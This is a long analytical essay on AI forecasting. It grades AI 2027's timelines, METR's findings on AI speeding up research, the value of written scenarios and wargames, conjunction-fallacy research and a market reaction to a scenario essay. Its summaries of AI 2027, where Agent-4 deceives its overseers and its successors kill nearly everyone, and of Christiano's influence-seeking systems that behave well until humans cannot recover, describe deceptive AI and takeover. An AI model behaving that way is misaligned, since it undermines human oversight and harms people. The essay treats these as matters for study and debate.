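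The model's accuracy on time horizons depends on which forecast is treated as the prediction. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central trajectory from the April 2025 model, taken from runs that match the story's timing, but only 0.66 times as fast as the faulty graph predicted. The authors reported both comparisons, and the first is the right test of the model, while the second is the right test of what most readers were told.

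Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of AI 2027's qualitative predictions to be on pace. AI 2027 predicted that AI agents sold as personal assistants would appear in mid-2025 and struggle to find users, while coding agents quietly began to change programming. OpenAI released such an assistant in July 2025, and few people used it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had annualized revenue of more than $500 million by September. AI 2027 also predicted that people would give coding agents instructions through workplace chat programs, but few did.

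The authors are grading their own work, and their choices affect the result. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the February result from 65% to 75%, and taking the median would have raised it to 84%. They chose the least flattering of these methods and published every prediction in a spreadsheet, which is reassuring. But for one important quantity, how much AI speeds up research, they supplied both the prediction and the estimate of what happened. They graded it as behind pace mainly because they had lowered their estimate of where it stood in early 2025. Vague predictions are also easier to call correct, and "most qualitative predictions are on pace" would be more convincing from someone who had expected them to fail.

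Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers a partial outside check on AI 2027, though it did not grade the scenario. It found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check automatically. This fits a scenario in which coding improves first, but it also suggests that coding scores are a poor guide to progress on other tasks.

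### Dates that moved both ways

The group replaced its original model in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which tracks effective compute and the research workforce and simulates AI's contribution to research in more detail. The forecasters have adjusted its output by judgement ever since. Their median forecast dates moved later at first and then much earlier, though the milestone they were forecasting also changed during that time.

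| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The April 2026 revision reflected both new data and a change of mind about what the data meant. METR had revised its tasks, and *METR Time Horizons* calculates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The AI Futures Project therefore shortened its estimates of the doubling time, with Kokotajlo's falling from 5.5 months to four. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon needed for Automated Coder, from three years to one. At a steady four-month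 doubling time, this change alone brings the forecast date for Automated Coder forward by about six months.

By August the group had lost some confidence in time horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group's earlier description of them as "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Nobody knew which horizon corresponds to Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and people disagreed strongly about how superexponential the growth should be. The group therefore added two other ways of setting the milestone in the model, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

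All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors took as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. This is fairly weak evidence, because the methods share the rest of the model and the same people chose the inputs. The ranges were also very wide. Lifland's 80% interval for Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ended in April 2030.

### The acceleration of late 2026

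In November 2026 the group changed its forecasts again, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

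The main measurement was Anthropic's version of a capability index that combines many benchmarks. Scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. A reader can get close to this by taking 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9:

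1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

They calculated that this put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based distribution, Kokotajlo's, had assigned less than a 4% chance to an acceleration this large by November.

The November figure and the summer grades of 75% and 70–90% measure different things, so they can differ without contradiction. The grades average many quantities across the industry, while the November figure covers only AI's contribution to AI progress at one company, the quantity that matters most for what happens next in the story. The figure is also less certain than "five months ahead" suggests. If the acceleration is 1.4 instead of 1.9, the same calculation gives only 1.32.

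Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other commentators independently reached similar conclusions, but they relied on the same document, so their readings don't add independent evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also placed events several months ahead of the story. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

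The group tried several methods for its new forecasts, which concern a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. At that point a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste (skill at choosing what to investigate) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
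| Extend the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the authors now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

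The last method in the table gives the earliest date and needs the most caution. It discards every simulated run that disagrees with the observation and bases its prediction on the rest. This is the right way to update a model whose structure is correct. But even in Kokotajlo's version, fewer than one run in 25 had made progress that fast, so the remaining runs are the model's most extreme. An observation this unlikely under the model is also evidence that something in the model is wrong, in which case the remaining runs may have matched it for the wrong reasons. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May moved the predicted dates later. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but could not reach a firm conclusion.

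### Structure, luck and open questions

Two design choices in the April 2025 model proved right. Its authors chose a doubling time of 4.5 months when METR's long-run figure was seven, and growth since then has been much closer to 4.5 months, at least when measured at a 50% success rate. They also included AI speeding up AI research, which a simple extension of METR's trend leaves out. If METR is right about Anthropic, that speedup is now large. The authors were right to expect it, though by August 2026 their newer model was underestimating its size.

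The apparent accuracy of the 2027 date owes more to luck than to the model. The first method gave a median of August 2027 for superhuman coding, which moved to November 2029 when its errors were corrected. The authors now expect AI to surpass human researchers, a harder milestone, in 2027. If they are right, the flawed version will have been closer than the corrected one. The bug made simulated AI too helpful too early, which may have made up for something the model left out. Removing it was still correct, because any such benefit was accidental.

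With the interpolation error fixed, the superexponential curve matched past time horizons quite well. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* says that this, too, was largely luck, because nobody had compared the curve with past data before publication. Such a comparison would have revealed the bug.

The data are still insufficient to settle the main dispute, which is whether horizons grow superexponentially. Starting from the one-hour horizon of March 2025, at 50% success, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives a horizon of 22 hours after 20 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon reaches 48 hours. The measured figure of 27 hours is closer to the first prediction, but the two differ by only a factor of about two, and METR changed its tasks in the meantime. By November 2027, the constant rate gives about three and a half working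 weeks and the superexponential one gives about a year and nine months of working time, so another year of measurements should be much more informative, if METR can find long enough tasks.

It is also unclear whether the feedback will keep getting stronger. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence. A twofold speed-up from extra research labour shows that a shortage of computing power for experiments doesn't prevent a speed-up of that size, but a shortage could still begin to matter later.

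Research also takes judgement as well as coding skill. In one of METR's November tests, AI models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI could meet the April 2025 definition of a superhuman coder on schedule without such judgement, because the definition covers carrying out experiments but excludes choosing them. The new 2027 forecasts depend on AI acquiring that judgement within about a year.

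## What does a written scenario add to a model?

A timelines model can estimate the month when AI overtakes human researchers, but it leaves out who notices first, what they want, and whether anyone able to stop the work hears about it in time. Someone who writes the same future as a story has to invent these details, and defenders of scenarios think authors learn a good deal from doing so.

### What a story makes its author decide

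A written scenario requires its author to put events in order. For *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) invented a history of 2022, treated it as fact, asked what would follow in 2023, and continued this way to 2026. He placed a US-China fight over chips, including export controls, in 2024, the year after a boom in AI. The United States actually imposed the controls in October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release set off the boom. A forecaster who only draws a curve of AI capabilities can't make this mistake, because the curve doesn't include government actions.

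Scenario writers also have to give people motives. Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion assumes that nobody pauses to check whether the AI is safe, which is easy to overlook in a set of equations. In a story, somebody learns about a problem and carries on anyway, and readers want to know why. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives competition as the reason, since the rivals of its fictional leading company, OpenBrain, are three to nine months behind.

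Finally, a scenario's details have to fit together, and readers can check whether they do if the details are more specific than "very rapid growth". In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), governments hold back superintelligence until 2040. A reader noticed a footnote that had the world economy growing by "200x orders of magnitude" in the 2030s, evidently a slip for 200-fold. Growing 200-fold in ten years means growing about 70% a year. But *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the scenario's economy as roughly doubling every year, which would make it about 1,000 times as large after a decade. The two descriptions may refer to different years.

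A coherent story can still be wrong. Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that he had often reached a step that seemed implausible, failed to think of a better one and moved on. Readers can't see where that happened unless the author tells them.

### The fork in AI 2027

*AI 2027* was written one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until the story reached an ending. That draft was then thrown away and the process started again. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies and governments involved, and on comments from more than 100 readers. The first ending completed was the one now called "race". The "slowdown" ending, which took several attempts, was added to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

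The two endings split in the autumn of 2027. OpenBrain's researchers have found inconclusive evidence that their newest AI, Agent-4, is deceiving them. A whistleblower has leaked it to the press, and a Chinese company is about two months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending they keep using it, and its successors eventually kill nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending they restrict it, establish that it has been lying and replace it with AIs whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but a small group ends up with enormous power.

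The key decision in *AI 2027* is how a handful of people respond to an inconclusive warning when a rival is close. This suggests practical questions they could settle beforehand, such as who sits on the committee, what evidence would be enough to stop, and how long a lead they would need to do so. Of these, the race model of Armstrong and colleagues covers only the lead, and its teams never have to interpret an ambiguous warning.

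The fork reflects the authors' choices, however. Kokotajlo complained in 2021 that most stories are written backwards from an ending the author has in mind. The slowdown branch was partly written that way, since the authors knew they wanted it to turn out better. It is therefore better evidence of what they think a good outcome would require than of what would follow if the committee voted to slow down. They could also have put the fork elsewhere, such as at an earlier decision about protecting AI models from theft, which would have given readers a different idea of which decision matters.

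### Two ways to lose control

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is a much sparser story, with no dates, companies or characters. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wanted to replace the familiar picture of a malicious AI that suddenly overpowers everyone, and he describes two other routes to catastrophe.

In one scenario, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", AI makes people much better at achieving whatever they can measure quickly, which is often not what they want. A police force, for example, can measure complaints and how safe people say they feel. AI helps it improve both numbers, at first by preventing crime and later by hiding information and suppressing complaints. Companies and legislatures also start to improve their measurements instead of the things those measurements were meant to track. People get richer for a while, and well-informed observers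 honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong. Human reasoning gradually loses its influence over where society is heading, and there may never be a moment when everyone recognises this.

The other route starts with training, which favours systems that perform well. A system that seeks influence will also perform well, because that is how it gains more influence. Such systems stay useful and harmless for as long as people could recover from their misbehaviour. As society automates more, it eventually becomes unable to recover if many systems fail together, and from then on the systems gain nothing by behaving well. A war or a serious cyberattack then sets off a cascade of failures, which Christiano calls "going out with a bang".

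Separating the routes is useful because their warning signs differ. The slow route may involve no accident at all. The sudden route may involve small ones, but Christiano points out that if people are good at fixing these, they may never see a medium-sized one before the catastrophe. Recovery could become impossible without any visible event marking the change. Many people assume that governments will act after the first serious AI accident, but a plan to wait for one could fail on both routes. This is easy to miss if "AI catastrophe" is treated as a single possibility.

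Christiano says that none of his concerns is new and that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be unlikely. The second point is a good reason to leave out names and dates, but without them nobody can check the scenario against what actually happens. Kokotajlo, who wanted more stories of this kind, regretted that Christiano's had no dates, durations or numbers.

### How the 2021 story compares with events

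*What 2026 looks like* can be graded, and *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 of its claims about 2022 to 2024. It rates 19 as right, nine as partly right or ambiguous and seven as wrong. The share rated fully right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. These counts are rough, because the grader spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo went through the whole story himself with an interviewer.

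| Claim, with its year in the story | What happened | Surprising in August 2021? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots attract paying users, and excitement about AI becomes extreme (2022–23) | Right | Partly; chatbots already had millions of users in China |
| Revenue pays back training costs within about a year (2023) | Right | Yes; few people were predicting it |
| The US and China fight over chips, with export controls (2024) | Right, but the controls came in 2022 | Yes, for their scale |
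| Running models for longer before they answer matters more than making them bigger (2025) | Largely right | Yes; the technique had no common name yet |
| Researchers set traps to see whether AIs will betray people, and argue about the confusing results (2025) | Right | Yes |
| AI matches experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy, and game training leads to useful agents (2025–26) | An AI played Diplomacy well in 2022, but agents came from training on coding, mathematics and web research | Yes |
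| AI assistants do valuable work (2026) | Right | Yes, for the date |
| New factories ease the chip shortage (2024) | Wrong; the shortage got worse | Somewhat |
| AI propaganda grows into a major political force (2024–26) | Little visible sign of it | No; many people feared this |
| The internet splits into territories with their own AI censorship and propaganda (2026) | Wrong | Yes |

This is an impressive record for a story published more than a year before ChatGPT. Most of the predictions about 2025 evaluated in *2025 in AI predictions* overestimated AI's capabilities, but Kokotajlo's story if anything underestimated them. He expected hundreds of millions of people to be using chatbots regularly by 2026, but told Collier that the number was already in the billions. The story didn't surprise every reader, since people he knew at AI companies thought in 2021 that it seemed about right. People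 are also less likely to grade stories that did badly, so one success is weak evidence of how well the method usually works.

It is also unclear how much of the success came from writing a story. Kokotajlo estimated the cost of training by taking Cotra's forecasts of hardware prices and algorithmic progress and assuming that both would improve about 50% faster. He predicted the technology by asking what the obvious next step would be once a model could predict text well. Both methods are ordinary extrapolation, and he thinks he was lucky to get some of the exact years right.

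Claims about society were less accurate than technical ones. In 2021 Kokotajlo expected technology companies, which were already moderating political speech, to do it with AI within five years while their opponents built rival systems. Instead Elon Musk bought Twitter, and other companies became more neutral or changed sides. Kokotajlo told Collier that he was probably wrong about propaganda, but nobody outside the platforms has the data to measure its effect, which he said could be anything from negligible to as large as he had written.

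A scenario can give dates and still be too vague to grade. Kokotajlo wrote that no models in 2024 would be "substantially bigger" than those of 2023. The 2025 grading lists this among his most impressive predictions, but Collier counts it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models in 2024.

### A plan written as a story

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a normative scenario. The project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China make a verified deal that delays it until 2040. They use the extra decade to work out how to make AI safe, spread its power widely and keep the process reversible. Even with the delay, society changes quickly, and by the mid-2030s just 8% of Americans are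 in paid work.

The plan fails if one of its steps would not work, or if somebody in the story has no reason to do what the plan requires, but not merely because governments ignore it. A reader of the announcement raised the second kind of objection. The plan seems to assume that by 2028 American leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence that they cannot separate from relations with China, but the reader thinks most politicians regard these as two unrelated issues. The plan also leaves the AI companies privately owned. If voters are frightened of AI and candidates are competing to look tough, the simplest promise is to take the companies over, and the Defense Production Act might give the government the power to do it. A government that believed in superintelligence strongly enough to make a deal with China would hardly leave it to private owners.

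This is a strong objection, and nobody could have raised it against a less detailed claim, such as that international cooperation would be helpful. But the scenario's length and strangeness may keep it from reaching the people who would have to carry it out. A commenter in the *AI 2040* thread on the Effective Altruism Forum asks who these scenarios are for, arguing that politicians neither know nor care about topics such as acausal trade (bargaining between parties who can't communicate).

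### Games in which players choose the branches

One author or team decides what everybody does in a written story, while each branch of a tabletop exercise depends on people who play different actors and don't know what the others are about to do. The best-documented example for AI is *Intelligence Rising*, a game that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge developed from 2018 onward. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play.

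Players usually form four teams: the American government, the Chinese government and two technology companies. Each turn covers two years. On each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among the available technologies. Teams make these choices at the same time and can keep some of them secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, considering each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength, and often rolling dice. The most advanced technology is transformative AI, which the game calls "radically transformative AI". When a team deploys it, a final dice roll determines whether it is safe.

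Some patterns came up again and again:

- Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events, and often surprised a leading team late in the game.
- Several teams often reached radically transformative AI on the same final turn.
- In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying.
- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and when one did, usually at least one party secretly broke it.
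- No team ever delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

The last pattern is relevant to the fork in *AI 2027*, where the committee in the slowdown ending holds back after the dangerous AI already exists. No team in these games held back at that point. Players who paused did so before the most advanced AI was available, and those games often ended better. This may mean that the realistic opportunity for restraint comes earlier than in *AI 2027*. It may also be a product of the rules, since a team that waits on the final turn has no later turn in which to act, and losing a game has no real consequences.

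How often an outcome occurred in the games can't be taken as its probability in the real world. Most players came by word of mouth from circles already interested in AI risk, and five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. The three facilitators had also designed the game, judged the players' actions and co-written the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the games. They also regularly compared notes, so the games are far from independent trials. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limitations.

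These problems don't affect every pattern equally. Governments in the game usually react too late, but this is close to an assumption, because the designers built the game so that companies would outpace any government that didn't plan ahead. Players tended to portray China as careful and consistent about AI safety. Most games took place in Britain and the United States, so this may only show what people there imagine about China. Even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

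The finding that nobody delayed deployment is more interesting, because players who already worry about AI risk ought to be unusually willing to wait. It is a how-possibly result like Schelling's: concern about safety among the people in charge may not be enough to make them stop. We can't tell from the games how often real executives would behave like this.

### Would plain argument have done as well?

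Kokotajlo's best example of a story revealing something new is the question of how companies would train chatbots to answer when asked whether they are conscious. He told Collier that he thought of it only because his story had reached a year in which huge numbers of people were talking to chatbots, and some of them would surely ask. He predicted that companies would start with flat denials, then move toward subtler replies because users were dissatisfied. Companies did start with denials, and some have moved away from them, though he now thinks he put too much weight on market pressure.

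Writing the story prompted Kokotajlo to think of the question, though someone could have made the whole argument in a paragraph without a story: millions of people will ask, so companies must choose an answer. Prompting the idea is a real benefit, but the evidence for it is his own recollection, and he advocates the method.

Other cases are weaker. Players of *Intelligence Rising* were stealing each other's AI models years before such theft became a common worry in policy circles, but the designers had already thought of it, since they gave every team cyber power. Christiano's contribution was to arrange concerns that had all appeared before as arguments. Plain argument can also produce checkable claims. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" argued, without a plot or characters, that AI could reach human level by 2027. A 2026 scorecard, also titled *Situational Awareness*,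 rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade.

Stories can also hide mistakes that a simple calculation would catch. In Kokotajlo's 2026, people play video games with their AI assistants. Processing a game's images in real time is very expensive and would bring in little extra revenue, though the scene seems natural enough. He told Collier that he should have done more "napkin math". Scenario games have a different weakness, because players resist futures they find strange. In *Intelligence Rising*, they often rejected the idea that one company could become rich enough to control the future, although the facilitators could point to the East India Company as a partial precedent.

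A more general objection is that many futures are possible, and they get harder to predict the further ahead one looks. A single detailed path therefore means less the further it extends, and it may mislead readers into thinking that its author is confident. Kokotajlo's declining scores from 2022 to 2024 fit this, though three years is limited evidence. *AI 2027* also depends on more predictions than his earlier story did. As he told Collier, it includes several further technological transitions, including an intelligence explosion, and each layer of speculation makes the whole less probable.

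People who write scenarios usually accept the objection to treating a story as a guide to what will happen, but reply that a concrete story gives critics something to dispute. Two people may both expect a "slow takeoff" and discover that they mean different things only when they read each other's stories. The reader who objected to Plan A could point to the exact steps that seemed wrong. This reply defends the story only as a way to start an argument, and it is strongest for the near future, where events can soon settle the dispute. By 2028 we should know whether American leaders connect AI with China as Plan A requires. An argument about whether 8% or 30% of Americans will have paid work in 2035 can go on for years without either side learning anything.

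## Do vivid scenarios distort judgement?

If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening once the previous one has happened, the whole story has a 35% chance of coming true (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). At 80% per step, the chance is 11%. A reader who considers each step separately will find it likely and may not notice how unlikely the whole story is. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview by the journalist Jasmine Sun on jasmi.news, Kokotajlo acknowledged that the probability of literally the *AI 2027* scenario was "extremely small".

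A story can be improbable even when the kind of outcome it describes is quite likely. Suppose AI could cause a deep recession in 20 mutually exclusive ways, each with a 2% chance. The recession would then have a 40% chance. Stories also contain details that the outcome doesn't need. In *AI 2027*, Vice President Vance wins the 2028 election, which Kokotajlo told Sun was simply his team's best guess. Leaving out the election result would make the story more probable and change little about the AI.

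Readers can therefore believe a story too readily because every step seems likely, or dismiss an outcome just because one story about it is far-fetched. Psychologists have mostly studied the first mistake.

### How detail raises estimates

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it requires an invasion as well as the suspension. Yet the second group's average estimate was more than three times as high. Two similar pairs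 of questions, including one for 245 students, gave smaller differences.

| Outcome | Average estimate for the outcome alone | Added cause | Average estimate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption drops 30% | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |
| Flood drowns over 1,000 people in North America | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |

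Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known example, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared about social justice at university, and 85% of them thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. The added detail fits the description, and people seem to judge probability by fit. In the question about Poland, the added detail supplies a cause, as authors do when they turn a claim about the future into a story. Even people who knew the subject made the same error. Physicians made it 91% of the time when they ranked a patient's likely symptoms.

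Some psychologists think these answers are more reasonable than they look, because people may take "probable" to mean "believable". That can't be the whole explanation, since 56% of students still chose the feminist bank teller when asked which statement to bet on. People might also take "suspend relations" to mean "suspend relations without an invasion". But the forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* explains that each group in Istanbul saw only one of the two statements, so nobody had a reason to read it that way.

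A better defence of the forecasters is that the question about Poland may have given the second group a realistic cause for the two powers to break off relations, when the first group couldn't think of one. In that case the first group's estimate was too low, and the scenario corrected it. Neither event happened in 1983, but both groups had put the chance below 1%, so the outcome doesn't show which estimate was more accurate. When a scenario raises people's estimates, the rise alone doesn't show whether the scenario has misled them.

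### Imagining one future, or several

Just imagining an event may make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, run before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a leading college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups did not differ in the season record they predicted. In both experiments, asking some students to explain the result they imagined made no further difference. The effect therefore seems to come from having the event in mind rather than from finding reasons for it,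 though the football result suggests that it doesn't influence every judgement.

Considering several futures is an obvious remedy, but it can also distort judgement. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the political scientist Philip Tetlock described scenario exercises he had tried on experts. Specialists on Canada, for instance, considered ways the country might stay together and ways Quebec might leave. Afterwards they gave higher probabilities to many of these futures, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%. In an invented example, an expert starts with 75% for a united Canada, 15% for a friendly separation and 10% for a bitter one. After a good story about each, the expert gives 70%, 30% and 20%, a total of 120%.

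Tetlock's "foxes", experts who draw on many ideas, usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. But the foxes were more prone to this error, apparently because they could find something convincing in every story.

### What reduces the effect

Tversky and Kahneman found that rewording a question could prevent many of the errors. They asked students what share of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what share had had a heart attack and were over 55. The second share can't be larger than the first.

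| Version of the question | Students who made the error |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, with an estimate of the share over 55 first | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, with an estimate of the number over 55 first | 11% |

Statistical training helped too, but mainly when people could compare the two statements directly. Someone who reads a scenario usually sees only the detailed version, like the second group in Istanbul. Readers can compensate by estimating how likely the outcome is before they read the story. For example, they could imagine 100 ways the next two years could go and estimate in how many of them American unemployment passes 10%, then in how many of those AI is the cause. The second number can't be larger than the first, and any difference is a reminder of other routes to the same outcome. With several scenarios, the probabilities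 should add up to 100%, including a share for futures that nobody has written.

Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help to set bounds on its probability. They objected to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities. A scenario follows one chain of likely steps, such as a plan that succeeds, and draws attention away from outcomes that can happen in many individually unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure.

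None of these experiments used a scenario about AI, and apparently nobody has published one that does. Such an experiment would be easy to run. One group would estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 without reading anything, a second would estimate it after reading *AI 2027*, and a third after reading an equally detailed story in which progress stalls. The nearest thing to a test so far happened by accident, on the stock market.

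### The Citrini episode

On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay in the form of a memo written in June 2028. It begins with a warning that it is "a scenario, not a prediction". In the story, AI improves and companies lay off office workers, who then spend less. Companies whose sales fall protect their profits by replacing more staff with AI. Citrini calls this "a feedback loop with no natural brake". By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 index of large American companies is 38% below its October 2026 peak.

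The essay names real companies. In it, AI shopping agents ruin DoorDash's business by checking every delivery service for the lowest price, and they hurt Mastercard and American Express by paying in digital currency to avoid card fees. Much of the detail is the kind that Tversky and Kahneman studied. Each step has a cause, and invented Bloomberg headlines give dated company results. A friend of the writers loses a $180,000 product manager job and ends up driving for Uber for $45,000.

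On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1%, and some of the companies in the story fell much more.

| Shares | Fall on 23 February | Reported causes |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 1.0% | Tariffs and fears about AI |
| American Express | 7.2% | Citrini's essay |
| Capital One | 8.8% | Citrini's essay |
| DoorDash | over 6.5% | Citrini's essay |
| KKR (private equity) | 8.9% | Weak software shares and a rival fund's limits on withdrawals |
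| IBM | 13.1% | An announcement by Anthropic |
| United Airlines | 4.8% | A snowstorm |

A lot else was happening at the time. CBA Newsroom's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026) reported that President Trump had announced temporary tariffs of 15% on Saturday, up from 10% the day before. According to The Edge Singapore, IBM had its worst day since 2000 after Anthropic said that its coding agent could modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM's computers. The market report *Stock Market Update* said that the investment firm Blue Owl had restricted withdrawals the week before, which was already hurting companies like KKR. WDEF's *US stocks drop after Trump ramps up his tariffs* reported that a new Anthropic security tool had pushed down cybersecurity shares.

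Investors had also been selling shares in companies they feared AI might hurt before the essay came out. According to *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026), the S&P 500 fell 1.6% on such fears on 12 February, a larger drop than the one after the essay's release.

The order of events on Monday doesn't show how much each cause mattered. Sosnick (2026), of the brokerage Interactive Brokers, was surprised that the index opened flat and briefly rose before fears about AI spread from software to financial companies. Investors might already have absorbed the news about tariffs, but the essay had also been public since Sunday. The pattern across companies is better evidence, because storms and COBOL don't explain why delivery and payment companies fell together. Barchart's *Stocks Finish Sharply Lower on Trade Uncertainty and AI Disruption Fears* also linked those falls to Citrini.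 *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore*, from Bloomberg Law, suggests that this may have been the first market dip partly caused by "a self-published work of fiction". In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the essay to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened thousands of listeners despite occasional reminders that it was a drama.

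We can roughly estimate how much investors' beliefs had to change to explain these price changes. In the story the index peaks near 8,000 and then loses 38%, falling to about 4,960, roughly 30% below its level in February 2026. If the essay had caused the whole of Monday's 1% fall, investors would have needed to raise the probability of the scenario by only about three percentage points, which isn't obviously foolish for people who had never considered the idea. American Express's 7.2% fall is harder to explain this way, because it would require a rise of at least seven points even if the company became worthless in the scenario. We can't tell from prices alone whether investors believed the part about card fees without believing in the crash, or overreacted to companies they had just read about.

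### Citadel's rebuttal

Within four days of the essay's publication, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a reply by its strategist Frank Flight, described in detail in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Flight pointed out that job postings for software engineers were 11% higher than a year earlier and that daily use of AI at work was stable. This evidence usefully describes early 2026, but most of the layoffs in Citrini's story come later.

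Flight's argument about computing power is stronger, because it directly addresses the claim that nothing would stop the spiral. Replacing office workers on that scale would take far more computing power than companies use now, which would raise its price. Once an AI costs more than a person for a given task, companies stop replacing people there. Citrini's story assumes that the cost of an AI coding agent falls almost to the cost of its electricity. The outcome depends far more on this assumption than on the headlines or the Uber driver, but a reader can easily miss it among those details.

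Flight also argued that Citrini got its accounting wrong. The essay's example is a company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million.

| Who | Change in yearly income |
|---|---|
| Workers | −$30 million |
| Suppliers of AI | +$15 million |
| Shareholders, or customers through lower prices | +$15 million |

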